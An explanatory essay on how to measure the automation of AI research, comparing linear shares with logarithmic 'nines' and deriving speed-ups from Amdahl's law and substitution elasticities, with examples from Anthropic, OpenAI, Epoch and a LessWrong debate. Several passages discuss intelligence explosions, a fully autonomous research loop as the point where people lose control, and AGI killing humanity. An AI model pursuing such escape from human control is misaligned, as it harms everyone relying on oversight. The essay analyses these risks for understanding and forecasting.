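# Linear and logarithmic measures of automation, and what they imply about an intelligence explosion

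## Two ways to measure how much of AI research is automated

AI research is the work of improving AI systems, which includes coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and evaluating the results. People used to do nearly all of it. The companies that build the most capable systems now give a growing share of it to their existing models, so AI progress could speed itself up. Forecasters disagree about how close that is, and some of the disagreement is about which measure of automation to track.

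The linear measure is the share of the work that AI does, so a move from 80% to 90% counts as much as a move from 10% to 20%. The logarithmic measure is the number of times the share left to people has shrunk tenfold, so a move from 90% to 99% counts as much as a move from zero to 90%. People who prefer the logarithmic measure usually think that the most capable people still needed determine how fast everyone else can work. Someone who hears that AI does 90% of a company's work may therefore conclude that automation is nearly complete, using the linear measure, or that it has barely begun, using the logarithmic one.

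*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It found little data on what AI research consists of, so it describes the work through the two main technical jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding. The report also includes the design and manufacture of better hardware, so far as it improves AI, which is a broader definition of AI research than most people have in mind.

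### Intelligence explosions and take-off speed

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and contemporary of Alan Turing, published the classic argument behind worries about self-improving machines in 1965 (Toner and colleagues date it to 1964). Suppose someone builds a machine that surpasses the cleverest people at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is an intellectual task, this machine can design a better machine than any person could. The better machine can design a better one still, and before long "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

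His argument starts from a machine that already beats people at everything. It leaves out the earlier period when AI does some of the research and people do the rest, which is when the choice of measure matters.

Most writers now use "intelligence explosion" for rapid, accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI. Some reserve the term for growth without limit in finite time, where the curve goes vertical at a particular date. If the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + …). If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), growth still outruns any exponential, but the total time grows without limit, so the curve never goes vertical. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation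 Forethought, argues that recent models inspired by economics make the vertical kind look easier to reach than it is, and that researchers have neglected the kind that accelerates without going vertical. The distinction probably doesn't matter much to most people who use the term because, according to the forum post *takeoff speed simple asymptotics in a toy model*, very few of them expect a literal mathematical singularity.

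For a long time, hardly anyone wrote down equations for an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes Anders Sandberg's 2010 survey of models of technological speed-up, which found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". People argued about it informally instead, and the exchange below is a late example.

Take-off speed describes how quickly AI goes from helping with research to far surpassing people. A fast take-off might last weeks or months, and a slow one decades. In the most troubling scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, AI handles a steadily rising fraction of research activities, then takes over those that people had kept for themselves, and finally runs the whole process. Capabilities may then expand very quickly if no lasting bottleneck appears. A bottleneck is an input so necessary that, while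 it is scarce, more of everything else adds little.

The workshop's participants disagreed about whether to expect this. Those with strong views fell mostly into two groups, one expecting quick progress to a high degree of automation and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. Some observers saw the tools researchers already used as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others thought they were closer to the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides assume different things about how AI research works. One group can find a percentage impressive when the other does not, and both can be reasoning correctly from their assumptions.

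### The exchange on LessWrong

Thane Ruthenis gave a clear early example of this in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, posted in December 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He argued that we can learn little from large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the general capability of a person. He thought language models' inability to open up new scientific fields on their own made them both limited and safe.

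A commenter objected that AI was already doing impressive science. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had just announced the discovery of 2.2 million new crystals, and the commenter thought a few dozen more results like that would surely include something revolutionary.

Ruthenis answered that the important thing was whether AI could run the whole research loop by itself. When it hit a problem it couldn't solve, the AI would have to figure out what it needed to learn, devise and carry out a procedure for learning it, apply the findings and start again. He called a human in the loop "a major bottleneck". Without one, research would move at the AI's speed, because the AI wouldn't have to wait for a person to understand the latest result and choose where to go next.

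Ruthenis supported this with a thought experiment. Trillions of digital copies of people each rerun a random-text generator a million times a second and publish only the outputs that happen to be important mathematical proofs. This would eventually produce discoveries, but all the credit would belong to whoever selected them. Language models need far fewer attempts than a random generator, but Ruthenis held that the person who decides what the model works on and which results to keep still does the most important part. In the thought experiment, the generator writes every word, so measuring automation by the share of text produced would put it at 100%, even though the process would yield no discoveries without people to select them.

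When another commenter asked what would change his mind, Ruthenis described a test. An AI writing analytical software runs into an unsolved mathematical problem. It recognises the problem instead of making up a solution, derives the missing theory (including any new concepts the theory needs), and finishes with software about as good as a human programmer would have written. AIs would have to do this routinely and in most fields. The other commenter pointed out that very few living people could pass such a test without help, and Ruthenis accepted that the bar was high.

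One commenter suspected that Ruthenis was fussing over the last 1% or 0.1% of human involvement. The commenter complained that people who went to elite schools and do elite work forget how many others the work depends on, including the technicians who keep a computing cluster running, the engineers who designed the hardware, and the workers in the factories and mines. In the commenter's example, 10 elite AI researchers are part of a crew of 1,000. If AI replaces one of the researchers and 90% of everybody else, the job takes about 110 people instead of 1,000.

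The figure of 109 is correct only if the 10 elite researchers are not counted in the 1,000, so that 100 others and 9 elite researchers remain. If the 1,000 includes them, the 990 others shrink to 99 and the total is 108. Either way, the workforce shrinks about ninefold while the elite goes from 10 to 9. The commenter's complaint was that someone who looks only at the elite will think almost nothing has happened.

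The reply's writer accepted the scenario but denied that focusing on the elite was a bias. The writer agreed that the linear scale matters for society at large, but thought the log scale matters more for how an intelligence explosion unfolds. Once AI does most of the routine work, people who can't keep pace with it stop adding much to further progress. The top contributors, meaning the people or institutions whose work adds most and is hardest to automate, then set the limit on progress. As an example, the writer suggested that AI companies might one day design and make their own chips because Nvidia, their main supplier, was too slow.

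The illustration is slightly awkward, but it shows how a slow contributor might be bypassed instead of holding everyone up. It assumes that the fastest institutions can take over the work of the slow ones, and chip manufacturing is among the hardest work in the economy to take over. If they can't, the supplier remains the bottleneck, however brilliant the researchers are. The commenter who gave the example of the 1,000 workers replied that automating the lower 90% to 99% of industrial work would be explosive enough without the elite.

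Ruthenis agreed ("Oh, totally") that AI could transform society while the most elite workers stayed irreplaceable. He was worried instead about AGI killing everyone, and he thought complete autonomy was crucial for that.

He says elsewhere in the thread that fast take-off "isn't load-bearing" for his argument, since an AGI at the level of a human genius would probably be enough to kill off humanity even if it never improved itself. The closed loop matters to him mainly as the point at which people can lose control. He also acknowledges that AI that only makes researchers more productive brings that point closer.

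The appeal to autonomy is therefore incomplete as an argument about speed, because it ignores how often the AI must consult a human. Consulting someone every ten minutes slows the AI enormously, while consulting someone once a month may hardly slow it at all, yet both count as having a human in the loop. Distinguishing these cases requires a quantitative measure, which is presumably what the commenter meant to suggest with "log-scale".

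### What "log-scale" could mean

Nobody in the thread defined the term or asked for a definition. The commenter who introduced it gave no formula and did not say what was on the axis. The surrounding comments fit two readings, a count of nines or a scale of ability levels.

The log scale in the thread measures how much of the work AI has taken over. This is different from a claim that often goes by a similar name, logarithmic returns to intelligence, which holds that ever larger improvements in a machine's intelligence produce only modest improvements in its ability to design the next one. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses chess programs to argue that such returns would prevent an intelligence explosion, and *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* makes a related claim about AI performance and computing power. Both claims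 concern how much a given input yields, so a person can accept them without accepting the log scale as a measure of automation, or the reverse.

**Nines.** Write *f* for the share automated, the fraction of a stated body of work that AI does. The remaining human share is 1 − *f*, and the number of nines is

−log₁₀(1 − *f*).

The name comes from engineering, where a service that runs 99.9% of the time has "three nines" of reliability.

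| Share automated (*f*) | Remaining human share (1 − *f*) | Hours left to people out of 1,000 | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 100 | 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 | 3 |

The steps down the first column shrink on the linear measure, from 40 percentage points to 9 and then 0.9. Measured in nines, they are 0.7, 1 and 1. The thread's figures also move in steps of one nine (90% to 99% of industrial tasks, the last 1% or 0.1% of human input), which is some evidence that its participants had something like this scale in mind.

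Complete autonomy can't be placed in the table, because at *f* = 100% the remaining human share is zero and the number of nines is infinite. This fits Ruthenis's view that a closed loop differs in kind from a nearly closed one. But the scale is rather poorly suited to questions about speed, since going from one hour of human work a month to none is an infinitely long step, while going from 900 hours to 90 is a step of length one.

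A more basic limit is that nines depend only on *f*, so they hold no information that the percentage lacks. In the example with 1,000 workers, AI has automated 89% of the jobs in the whole workforce, or 0.97 nines, but only 10% of those among the elite researchers, or 0.05 nines. By both measures, the workforce as a whole is highly automated and the elite is almost untouched. So the two commenters differ on this example because they count different people, not because of the switch from a linear to a logarithmic scale.

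**A ladder of ability.** The other reading builds that choice in. It ranks all the contributors from easiest to hardest to replace and measures how far up the ranking AI has reached. In a crew of 1,000, AI might have passed everyone but the top 100, then everyone but the top 10, then everyone but the last person. The ladder is logarithmic because each rung has a tenth as many people above it as the rung before. The remark about the most capable people and institutions becoming the bottleneck fits this reading better than the one based on nines.

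A ladder can also consist of tasks. Another commenter under the post imagined an economy with 26 core tasks, labelled A to Z from easy to hard, in which language models could learn to do A to Q but never R to Z. The commenter was arguing about policy, that cheap automation of the easy tasks would weaken the incentive to develop riskier methods for the hard ones, but the example is also useful for measurement. If the tasks are of equal size, AI does 17 of the 26, which is 65% of the work and a bit under half a nine. One can't tell from either figure that progress has stopped for good at Q without looking at which tasks are left.

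If AI replaces people from the bottom up and everyone's work counts equally, the two readings agree, and one nine means that AI has surpassed everyone except the top tenth. Real automation may not follow this pattern. Suppose two laboratories each have 1,000 staff, all working the same hours, and AI takes over 90% of the total hours in each. In the first, it replaces the 900 most replaceable people and leaves the other 100 as busy as before. In the second, it takes over 90% of each person's hours, including those of the ten best researchers.

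AI does 90% of the work in both laboratories, so both have reached one nine. On the ladder, AI has passed nine tenths of the staff in the laboratory that lost 900 people, and nobody in the one that kept everyone. Yet if the best researchers determine how fast research goes, it probably speeds up more in the laboratory that kept everyone, because its ten best researchers now have ten times as many hours for the work that only they can do. In the laboratory with 100 people left, the ten best have no more time than before.

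## Deciding what a percentage of automation counts

Both laboratories at the end of the last section had automated 90% of their hours, but only one had replaced any staff. A percentage of automation is therefore meaningful only with a known unit (lines of code, hours, people, tasks or money) and a known weighting, which is how much each item adds to the total.

### One laboratory, four percentages

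A hypothetical laboratory repeatedly runs the same kind of research project. Before it had AI, each project took 1,000 hours of staff time.

| Task | Staff hours before AI | Staff hours now |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 400 | 40 |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 200 | 60 |
| Analysing results | 200 | 200 |
| Choosing ideas and designing experiments | 150 | 150 |
| Deciding what to scale up | 50 | 50 |
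| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

AI now writes 95% of the lines of code and does most of the monitoring, while people direct it and check its output. Everyone's time costs the laboratory $200 an hour, so the staff cost of a project has fallen from $200,000 to $100,000. Running the AI costs another $25,000.

| Unit | Calculation | Share automated | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | AI's share of the lines written | 95% | 1.3 |
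| Hours | 500 of the original 1,000 staff hours saved | 50% | 0.3 |
| Tasks | AI does most of 2 tasks out of 5 | 40% | 0.2 |
| Cost | $25,000 of the $125,000 spent | 20% | 0.1 |

The laboratory could truthfully publish any of these figures, but only the share of hours can go straight into a speed-up formula. The simplest formula divides 1 by the share of the work left to humans. Half the hours remain, so the same staff can complete projects twice as fast if nothing else causes delays. Using the 95% would give a twentyfold speed-up, which is wrong because people still spend 400 hours per project on tasks that don't involve AI. Even if coding and monitoring took them no time, they would be only 2.5 times as fast.

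The count of tasks becomes usable when combined with the hours they take. Coding and monitoring used to take people 600 hours and now take them 100, which gives the saving of 500. AI's share of spending is a poor measure because it depends on the price of AI. If that price halved, the share would drop from 20% to 11%, even though the AI did as much work as before. The fall in the wage bill for the same work is more useful. Here it is 50%, the same as the fall in hours, because everyone's time costs the same.

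### Lines of code

The automation figures that people hear most often are probably shares of code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's parent company, Alphabet, for a later figure of 50%, and a figure of 75% has also circulated. The three figures show a trend only if they count the same thing. A line that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool and a line written by an agent (an AI system that carries out a whole task by itself) can both count as AI-generated. Google also writes code for maps, phones and advertising, so its figures don't measure how much of AI research is automated.

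According to *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code has been added to the company's shared codebase, so the figure excludes drafts that engineers threw away.

The company was also merging about eight times as much code per day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while staff estimated that their output had risen about fourfold. As The State of AI notes, Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain.

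AI's share of the code may have gone from almost nothing to more than four fifths without much change in the amount that people write. Suppose the eightfold growth in volume started when people wrote nearly everything, and call the old volume 100 lines. The new volume is 800 lines. If AI writes 80% of them, people write the other 160, which is more than they wrote before, though growth in staff might explain some of that. The headline of The Decoder's article on the same document, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher share. At 90%, people would write 80 lines.

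The share of code written by AI shows how much of the text AI produced. It leaves out work that produces no code, such as review, and that work has become the constraint at Anthropic. The Next Web reports that code there now waits for people to review it.

### Hours, and work that nobody would have paid for

Hours cover everything people do at work, including reading, arguing and waiting for a run to finish. Companies rarely measure hours, so most published evidence comes from asking staff. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers in August 2025. They said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive.

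Neither the 60% nor the 50% is the share of work automated. People can use Claude in 60% of their work and still do most of that work themselves. Someone who is 50% more productive does the same work in two thirds of the time, which saves about 33% of the hours if the estimate is right and the extra output is of the same kind as the old.

In the survey, staff said that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with. If that figure and the 60% use the same unit, then Claude helped with 60 of every 100 units of work, and about 16 of those were new. People would have done the other 84 units anyway, and Claude helped with 44 of them, or 52%.

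New work like this can be valuable, since a chart that nobody had time to draw may reveal a bug that would have ruined a month of experiments. But if a chart would have taken a person a day, and nobody thought it was worth that long, then counting it as a day of automated research probably overstates its value.

Suppose AI in the invented laboratory also produces charts and summaries that would have taken people 500 hours. The share automated, measured in hours of human work, rises from 50% to 67% (1,000 of 1,500 hours), but the project finishes no sooner unless the charts and summaries help. If they would have taken people 9,000 hours instead, the share reaches 95%, or 1.3 nines, while people still work the same 500 hours. Ruthenis's random-text generator is the extreme case of this problem.

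This kind of inflation is especially bad for the logarithmic measure, since anyone can add a nine by having AI do enough easy extra work. The remedy is to fix the body of work in advance and measure how many hours people still need for it, much as statisticians track price inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year. The chosen body of work becomes outdated as research changes, so someone has to update it occasionally and judge which new work matters.

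Chan and colleagues suggest using software to record how researchers spend their time, instead of relying on their recollection. The software would distinguish ordinary research, such as designing experiments or debugging, from directing AI and reviewing its output. A large shift from ordinary research to directing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. But the software can't record the time someone spends thinking about a problem on the way home, and current timesheets don't show how long tasks took before AI. In the invented laboratory, coding takes up 8% of staff time today, so someone who saw only the timesheet might think that automating it had never mattered much.

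Surveys can also be inaccurate. Chan and colleagues point out that people may overrate a tool because it is new, underrate it once they take it for granted, or leave out a fully automated task because they no longer think of it as their job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised a similar problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. The review refers to METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get answers from surveys of this type that match what a measurement would show.

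### People and money

Headcount is a convenient measure because companies already record it. But it reflects automation only when somebody leaves or the company doesn't hire, so it doesn't show when AI takes over half of everyone's job. Headcount can even rise as automation increases. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive, and a company may then want more researchers. Funding and changes of strategy also affect hiring. Growth or shrinkage in a research staff is therefore weak evidence of how much work has been automated.

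To measure automation by spending, Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share, which they define as the percentage of AI research and development spending that goes to computing power. A rise could mean that machines are replacing people, but it could equally mean that a company is training bigger models with the same staff doing the same work. The capital share on its own is therefore weak evidence about automation. A breakdown of how the company uses its computing power would be more informative, because automation should shift computing power towards running models internally.

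### Epoch's list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. Their standard source for the United States is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that the database is too coarse to describe AI R&D. The occupation closest to AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

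Epoch's replacement has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, splits into monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping models available to users, and each of those splits into tasks. Epoch rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5.

The percentage calculated from such a list depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If a job has two tasks and AI does one, the share is 50%. If the automated task is then split into five, AI does five tasks out of six, or 83%, although it does the same work as before. Epoch's rule is to split a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Epoch also divided tasks more finely where they require "taste", such as judging whether a training method deserves a larger trial, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it.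 The rule makes sense for identifying the tasks AI can't yet do, but the resulting tasks may differ in length and importance, so a plain count of them would still be misleading.

Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective and presents the list as a first attempt. It also says that even a perfect list of human tasks could go wrong, because AI systems may not need some of them. For example, researchers write memos to share their findings, but AI systems might exchange results in some other way. A tracker would then still count memo writing as not yet automated, even though the task no longer matters.

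### The index of work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a statistic based on Epoch's scale, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The table gives the meaning of each level and the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at that level in August. Anthropic published the 26% figure and reported that no work was fully autonomous and that more than 90% was at level 3 or above. The remaining entries follow by subtraction.

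| Level | What AI does | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Under 10% for levels 0 to 2 together |
| 1, marginal | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | Over 64% |
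| 4, leads | Most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a Level 5 AI would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement.

How many nines Anthropic has reached depends on which level counts as automated. Counting everything from "collaborates" upwards gives more than one nine, counting only what Claude leads gives 0.13 nines, and counting only autonomous work gives zero. All three figures come from one month's ratings of the same work.

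To build the index, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal work records, and had its own models make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model might give another model too much credit. The records could also overstate AI's contribution because Slack doesn't capture human contributions such as a lunch conversation that changes the course of a project.

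The growth is more striking than the level. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% six months later, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. (The Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives 1% in March instead.) Some of this growth may come from the threshold between levels 3 and 4. If many tasks were just below "leads" in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them to level 4 at once. The rise is good evidence that people changed how they work with Claude, but weaker evidence that research sped up in the same proportion.

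The 26% can't go into a speed-up formula either, because people still spend time supervising. Suppose the index weights work by the hours it used to take. If supervision takes a tenth of those hours, the work that Claude leads saves 23% of the total; if it takes half, the saving is 13%. If AI also saves only 30% of the hours on work at the "collaborates" level, that adds another 19 percentage points or more, so looking only at the "leads" figure could miss half of the effect. METR made a related complaint that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked that research might accelerate substantially before full automation.

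Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly. The closest thing to an update since August is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the pace of the research, not the share of it that Claude does. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a 5 November statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

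### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI makes its claim without a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities".

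The definition covers what the system can do, but not how much of OpenAI's research consists of such tasks, how often staff hand them over, or how much help the system needs. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A task that needed intervention still counts as a success for the AI, but using the AI might have saved anywhere from very little of the time to nearly all of it.

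If the top contributors set the pace, the words about priorities matter most. An intern that works unaided for several days on a problem someone else chose and defined has taken over many hours of work, but perhaps none of the most important decisions.

### Measuring decisions and results

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics and recommend reading them together, because each has gaps that others can fill. One of the proposed experiments would give the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If the mixed teams do best, people still add something, though how much depends on the tasks and on how expert the people are. Such trials are also expensive to run.

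The proposal most relevant to the dispute over the two measures is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run or how to divide computing power among teams. For each decision, staff would record whether AI had generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the documents, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial the AI's involvement was. These decisions take up few hours, so they barely affect an hours-weighted share of automation, but AI's part in them is the most important thing to know if the top contributors do set the pace.

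Staff may have reason to understate how much they relied on AI, and a company can let AI make more decisions even if it makes them badly. The answers would also reveal a company's strategy, so companies are unlikely to publish them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. They suggest the same for the capital share and the breakdown of computing power.

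Another approach is to measure research results instead of the division of labour. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist asks AI developers to publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, where lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since gone below 0.8. This measure doesn't require deciding what counts as a task or who led it. But perplexity also falls when a company trains a model with more computing power, so a faster decline wouldn't show how much AI's work on the research contributed. Working that out still requires estimating the hours that AI saves.

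## Turning a share of work into a speed-up

Computer engineers have a rule for converting saved hours into a speed-up. Gene Amdahl gave the argument for it in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), when other engineers hoped to make computers much faster by joining many processors together. Extra processors don't speed up the part of a program that has to run one step after another. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl put that part at about 40% of the instructions that computers then executed. If 40% of a program can't be split among processors, the program can run at most 2.5 times as fast, however many processors it has. The same reasoning applies to research if AI takes the place of the extra processors and people do the part that can't be handed to AI.

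### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes a year when people do all the work. AI takes over a fraction *f* of it and does that part *s* times as fast, so that part now takes *f*/*s* of a year. People still need 1 − *f* of a year for the rest. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

In the last section's hypothetical laboratory, coding and monitoring used to take 600 of every 1,000 hours and now take 100, so *f* is 0.6 and *s* is 6. The speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.1), or 2, which matches the earlier calculation from the 500 hours saved. A calculation that starts from the hours saved shouldn't also apply *s*, because those hours already account for the time people spend directing and checking the AI.

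| Share automated (*f*) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI's part takes no time, *f*/*s* is zero and the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*). Each additional nine multiplies the speed-up by ten. Going from 80% to 90% doubles the speed of research, while going from 10% to 20% raises it by only an eighth. This is the mathematical case for the logarithmic measure, and it holds even if nobody is a genius, as long as people must still do some work that everyone else has to wait for.

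In the middle column, where AI is only 10 times as fast as people, the second nine doesn't even double the speed of research, and no number of further nines can take the speed-up past 10. Nines track speed only while *s* is much larger than 1/(1 − *f*). Someone who claims that AI does 99% of the work therefore also needs to say how long the AI takes, including the time people spend supervising it.

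At low shares the choice of measure hardly matters, because 1/(1 − *f*) is close to 1 + *f* when *f* is small. Anthropic's figure of 26% of work "led" by Claude is in this range. The savings calculated for it in the last section, 13% to 23% of the hours, give speed-ups of about 1.15 to 1.3. Including work at the "collaborates" level raises the higher figure to about 1.7. Any of these speed-ups would be a big change for a research company, whichever measure is used.

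### When one task can make up for another

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs the same amount of every task, however fast one of them becomes. But researchers can change how much of each task they do. If code takes almost no time to write, they may run ten rough experiments instead of spending a week designing one.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. At very high values, the tasks are nearly interchangeable, so cheap code could replace good ideas altogether.

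The value σ = 1 lies in between, and economists call it the Cobb-Douglas case. Research output is then a product: multiply together the output of every task, each raised to the power of its share of the work. Take ten equally important tasks, so that each has the power 1/10. If AI makes one task yield *s* times as much as before, total output rises by a factor of *s*^0.1. If AI does this for five tasks, the factor is *s*^0.5. For any share *f*,

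speed-up = *s*^*f*, and so log(speed-up) = *f* × log *s*.

With *s* = 10, every extra ten percentage points of automation multiplies the speed of research by 1.26, whether the move is from 10% to 20% or from 80% to 90%. This is the case for the linear measure. (The formula leaves out what the freed people do next. If they spread themselves over the remaining tasks, they add at most another 44%.)

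The Cobb-Douglas case gives implausible results when *s* is very large. If AI could do unlimited amounts of even one task, such as formatting charts, then *s*^*f* would be infinite and research would be infinitely fast. Ruthenis's random-text generator is a counterexample. So σ = 1 may be a reasonable approximation when AI makes a task five or ten times as productive, but probably not when AI can do almost unlimited amounts of it.

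### Free AI and people who change jobs

For values of σ below 1, tasks can make up for each other a little, but a scarce one eventually becomes a bottleneck. Economists use a general formula for combining equally important tasks, where *x* is the output of each task:

total output = (average of *x*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

At σ = 0.5 both powers equal −1, so using the formula means taking the reciprocal of each task's output, averaging the reciprocals, and taking the reciprocal of that average. An example is a team of ten people with ten tasks.

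1. Before AI, each person does one task and produces 1 unit of it. The reciprocals are all 1, so their average is 1 and total output is 1.
2. AI takes over nine tasks and supplies unlimited amounts of them at no cost. Their reciprocals fall to zero. The tenth is still 1, so the average is 0.1 and total output is 10.
3. The nine people with nothing to do join the tenth, and together they produce 10 units of the last task. Its reciprocal is now 0.1, the average is 0.01, and total output is 100.

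The general case goes the same way. When σ is below 1, the power (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so tasks with unlimited output add nothing to the average. The remaining tasks make up a fraction 1 − *f* of the total, and each now has 1/(1 − *f*) times as many people. The average is therefore (1 − *f*) × (1/(1 − *f*))^((σ − 1)/σ), which simplifies to (1 − *f*)^(1/σ). Raising that to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives

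speed-up = (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0 this reduces to 1/(1 − *f*), the limit of Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5 it is 1/(1 − *f*)².

| Share automated (*f*) | σ = 0, AI free | σ = 0.5, AI free | σ = 1, AI yields 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 9.8 |

If AI is free and σ is below 1, the logarithm of the speed-up equals the number of nines divided by 1 − σ. The logarithmic measure is therefore the right one for any such σ, but the effect of each nine depends on σ. Each nine multiplies the speed-up by 10 at σ = 0 and by 100 at σ = 0.5.

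The 10,000 rests on two generous assumptions, so it is not a forecast. If AI made each automated task only ten times as productive, the speed-up at σ = 0.5 would be about 10 at both 90% and 99%. The other assumption is that anyone can do whatever work is left. If the nine freed people are programmers who don't know which experiments are worth running, step 3 never happens and the team's speed-up stays at 10. When nobody can move, the power changes from −1/(1 − σ) to −σ/(1 − σ), so at σ = 0 automating 99% of the work gives no speed-up.

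The LessWrong commenter who preferred the log scale had roughly this worry. In the laboratory that replaced its 900 most replaceable people, the ten best researchers are as busy as before. Whether research there speeds up depends on whether the other 90 who remain can take over some of what those ten do, and on how far abundant code and analysis can make up for the shortage of good decisions.

### How economists came to model automation this way

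The idea of automation as machines taking over one task after another comes from growth economists. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, trace their version to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. In Zeira's model, a unit of labour produces a unit of each task until that task is automated, after which a unit of capital (in effect, machines) can do the same. The tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas production function, and the automated share of tasks becomes the exponent on capital.

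In Zeira's model, long-run growth in output per person equals *g*/(1 − *f*), where *g* is the growth rate of technology from other sources. If *g* is 1% a year, growth is 2% with half the tasks automated and 10% with nine tenths automated. The remaining human share is back in the denominator, even though σ = 1, because a growing economy keeps buying more machines, so each automated task keeps yielding more. The linear measure is correct for a given *s*, but *s* rises as the economy grows.

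The model also implies that growth and capital's share of income should have risen as automation spread. But in the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Something must have offset the effects of automation. Perhaps people invented new tasks as quickly as machines took over old ones.

The economist Robin Hanson considered the order in which jobs are automated in his 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Computers first do the few jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, then spread to others as they get cheaper. At first, better computers raise wages because they make the work that only people can do more valuable. Later, computers can do that work too, and wages can fall. Hanson's ranking of jobs resembles the ladder of tasks from A to Z in the LessWrong thread, and it shows why the early effects of automation can be a poor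 guide to the later ones.

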